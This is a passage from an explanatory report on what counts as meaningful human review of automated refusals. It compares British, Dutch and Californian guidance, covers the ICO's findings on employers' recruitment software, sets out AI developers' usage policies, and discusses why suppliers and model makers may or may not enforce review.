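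The draft may contain a loophole for rule-based systems. The ICO does not count a decision as automated when software applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. This exclusion fits the case of a 40-year-old man who is refused a pension that starts at 67 because of his date of birth. But an agency might also claim it for a rule that refuses everyone whose declared wages differ from their employer's report, even though those cases require a judgment about why the figures differ.

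The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance in July 2025. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), covers working conditions in more detail than the British text, with questions about how long reviewers have for each case, whether they must complete a minimum number a day, and whether they suffer for disagreeing with the software. The regulator describes the draft as a tool for organisations and not a checklist, so a deployer cannot pass or fail by counting answers.

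California's test is the shortest. The person must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

| Condition | British draft | Dutch consultation draft | California | What a software log can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the result takes effect, in every case | Asks at which points people step in | The person must be able to make or change the decision | Any refusal issued before a review |
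| Authority | Discretion to alter the decision | Also asks about obstacles and penalties | Authority to make or change it | Permissions and overrides, but not fear of a manager |
| Understanding | Knows the system's logic, limits and risks | Also knows how often it is wrong | Can interpret and use the output | Training records and results on planted errors |
| Evidence | Considers the data behind the decision | Can add facts that the software lacks | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Which documents the reviewer opened, but not whether she read them |
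| Time | Not a separate criterion | Asks about time per case and daily targets | Not a separate criterion | Minutes per file and cases per day |

Timing is the easiest condition to verify, and an architectural constraint can guarantee it. Understanding and attention are harder to verify, and tests give the best evidence of them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests planting errors for reviewers to find, which it calls "mystery shopping".

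Logging overrides can also discourage staff from making them. The Dutch regulator cites Polish employment offices, where staff were told in their handbook that the system recorded every change they made to a jobseeker's profile. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check their corrections, and they rarely overrode the algorithm. An agency can reduce this effect by logging agreement in the same detail as disagreement and asking for a reason in both cases, so that a caseworker has as much to explain when accepting a wrong refusal as when reversing it.

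Deployers without such records may be unable to defend themselves even if their staff do careful work. In a letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service, the tax authority reported the regulator's concern that human review of cases selected by the tax authority's software was not always meaningful, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it was.

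### Rejected at a glance

The ICO's inquiry into recruitment is the best evidence that deployers misjudge their own reviews. It drew on voluntary discussions with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most told the regulator that their software only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice many were using it to make the decisions.

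In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks job candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. She reads the green candidates' files carefully, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

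Only the successful candidates get a human decision instead of a machine's, and a deployer's average review time would hide this. Suppose a manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 candidates marked green and five seconds on each of 180 marked red. Her average of just over a minute per candidate may look acceptable, but she has spent 200 minutes on the people she might hire and 15 on those she rejected. A log should therefore report review times separately for approvals and refusals.

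The finding also casts doubt on official statistics. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and suggests that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But if other deployers overstate that involvement as these employers did, the count misses many refusals made without real review.

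Suppliers had a part in this too. Many had not designed or marketed their tools to reject candidates, but employers used them that way. The ICO now expects suppliers to review the design and marketing of their products. A warning in the brochure would probably add little, since the employers' managers had already been told in training to look at everyone. A supplier could do more by hiding the colours until the manager has opened each candidate's answers, though the manager could still click through the answers without reading them.

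### What AI laboratories require

A deployer may also have to follow the rules of the company whose language model it uses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict automated decisions in sensitive fields, but their requirements differ.

| Company | What its policy requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Review by a qualified person with authority to change the result, before anyone acts on it; benefit and insurance approvals are exempt if "wholly favorable" | How long or how carefully the person must look |
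| OpenAI | No automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive fields "without human review" | What the reviewer must be able to change |
| Google | No automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk fields "without human supervision" | Whether anyone has to look at the individual case |

Anthropic's wording is the closest to prior review. Google's wording, in the December 2024 version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, focuses on decisions that harm people, as the case for review gates does. But its term "supervision" is weak. An insurer might claim to supervise its system by having a manager look at a weekly chart of denial rates, which would satisfy neither the British nor the Californian test.

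Google's rule, like the other two, is a condition of use that isn't technically enforced. The model returns text to the customer's program, which either shows it to a caseworker or posts it to Pruitt.

### Why a model maker may not see the refusal

Suppose Pruitt's agency uses a language model to total her pay slips, compare that total with the employer's report, and draft a letter explaining the mismatch. The agency's own code then applies the threshold and refuses her. The model's maker handles those three tasks but cannot see the computer where the decision is made.

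Even when a model's maker can see a refusal, it may also be unable to tell whether a person made the decision. A caseworker who has spent 20 minutes on a file may ask the model to draft the refusal letter, and her request could be identical to one from a program that refuses people automatically. The same text might also come from a training exercise or a test. If the maker blocked all such letters, it would mostly obstruct agencies that follow its rules, since the others could write their letters from a template. If the customer runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, the maker can't see the requests or the letters.

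Refusals are somewhat easier to detect when an agent carries them out. An agent that can update records receives a description of each action it can take, and an action called "deny claim" is a strong sign that the agent may refuse someone. The maker could require a signed human approval before its agent uses such an action. But the customer writes the descriptions and could call the same action "set status to 7", which would not show that it is a refusal.

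The maker of a claims system is in a much better position because the system's database holds the amount Pruitt asked for, the amount the agency will pay, the status of her claim and the account of anyone who opened it. The maker can define an adverse decision by its effect and prevent the system from recording one without a caseworker's signature. A supplier that sells only a score falls between the two, because it knows what the score is for but not what the customer does with it. The credit bureau in the Schufa case was in the same position.

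Colorado's law takes account of what a supplier knows about how its product will be used. It counts a company as a developer if it makes a component designed, marketed or contracted for use in covered decisions, but not if the component ends up in such a system without the company's actual knowledge. Article 25 of the AI Act similarly shifts the supplier's duties to a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose. An agency that built its own eligibility checker from a general chatbot could therefore become both supplier and deployer, leaving nobody outside the agency to build in human review that it couldn't switch off.

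### Who has a reason to lock the gate

A supplier that knows its software refuses people may still prefer to let its customers decide whether a human reviews the refusals. If one of two competing suppliers builds review into its system and the other makes it a setting, an agency that wants to keep its options open will buy the system with the setting. Even suppliers that believe in review could lose business by requiring it. A law that applied to all suppliers would remove that disadvantage, and so would a large buyer, such as a federal programme, that paid only for systems with built-in review.

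Rules on fault could encourage suppliers either to build human review into the system or to leave it as a setting. In discrimination lawsuits over covered decisions, Colorado divides liability according to relative fault, and a developer is generally not liable if the deployer used the system outside its intended or documented use. The law also voids contract terms that shift a developer's or deployer's liability for its own discrimination to the other party.

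That encourages suppliers to write clear instructions, including on meaningful human review where it applies, which Davis Wright Tremaine list among suppliers' duties. But it may also reward a supplier for writing "do not refuse anyone without human review" in the manual while selling software with a setting that allows such refusals. If a customer turns the setting on, the supplier can point to the manual. Legislators could close that gap by allowing this defence only if the supplier had also built the restriction into the software, wherever technically feasible.
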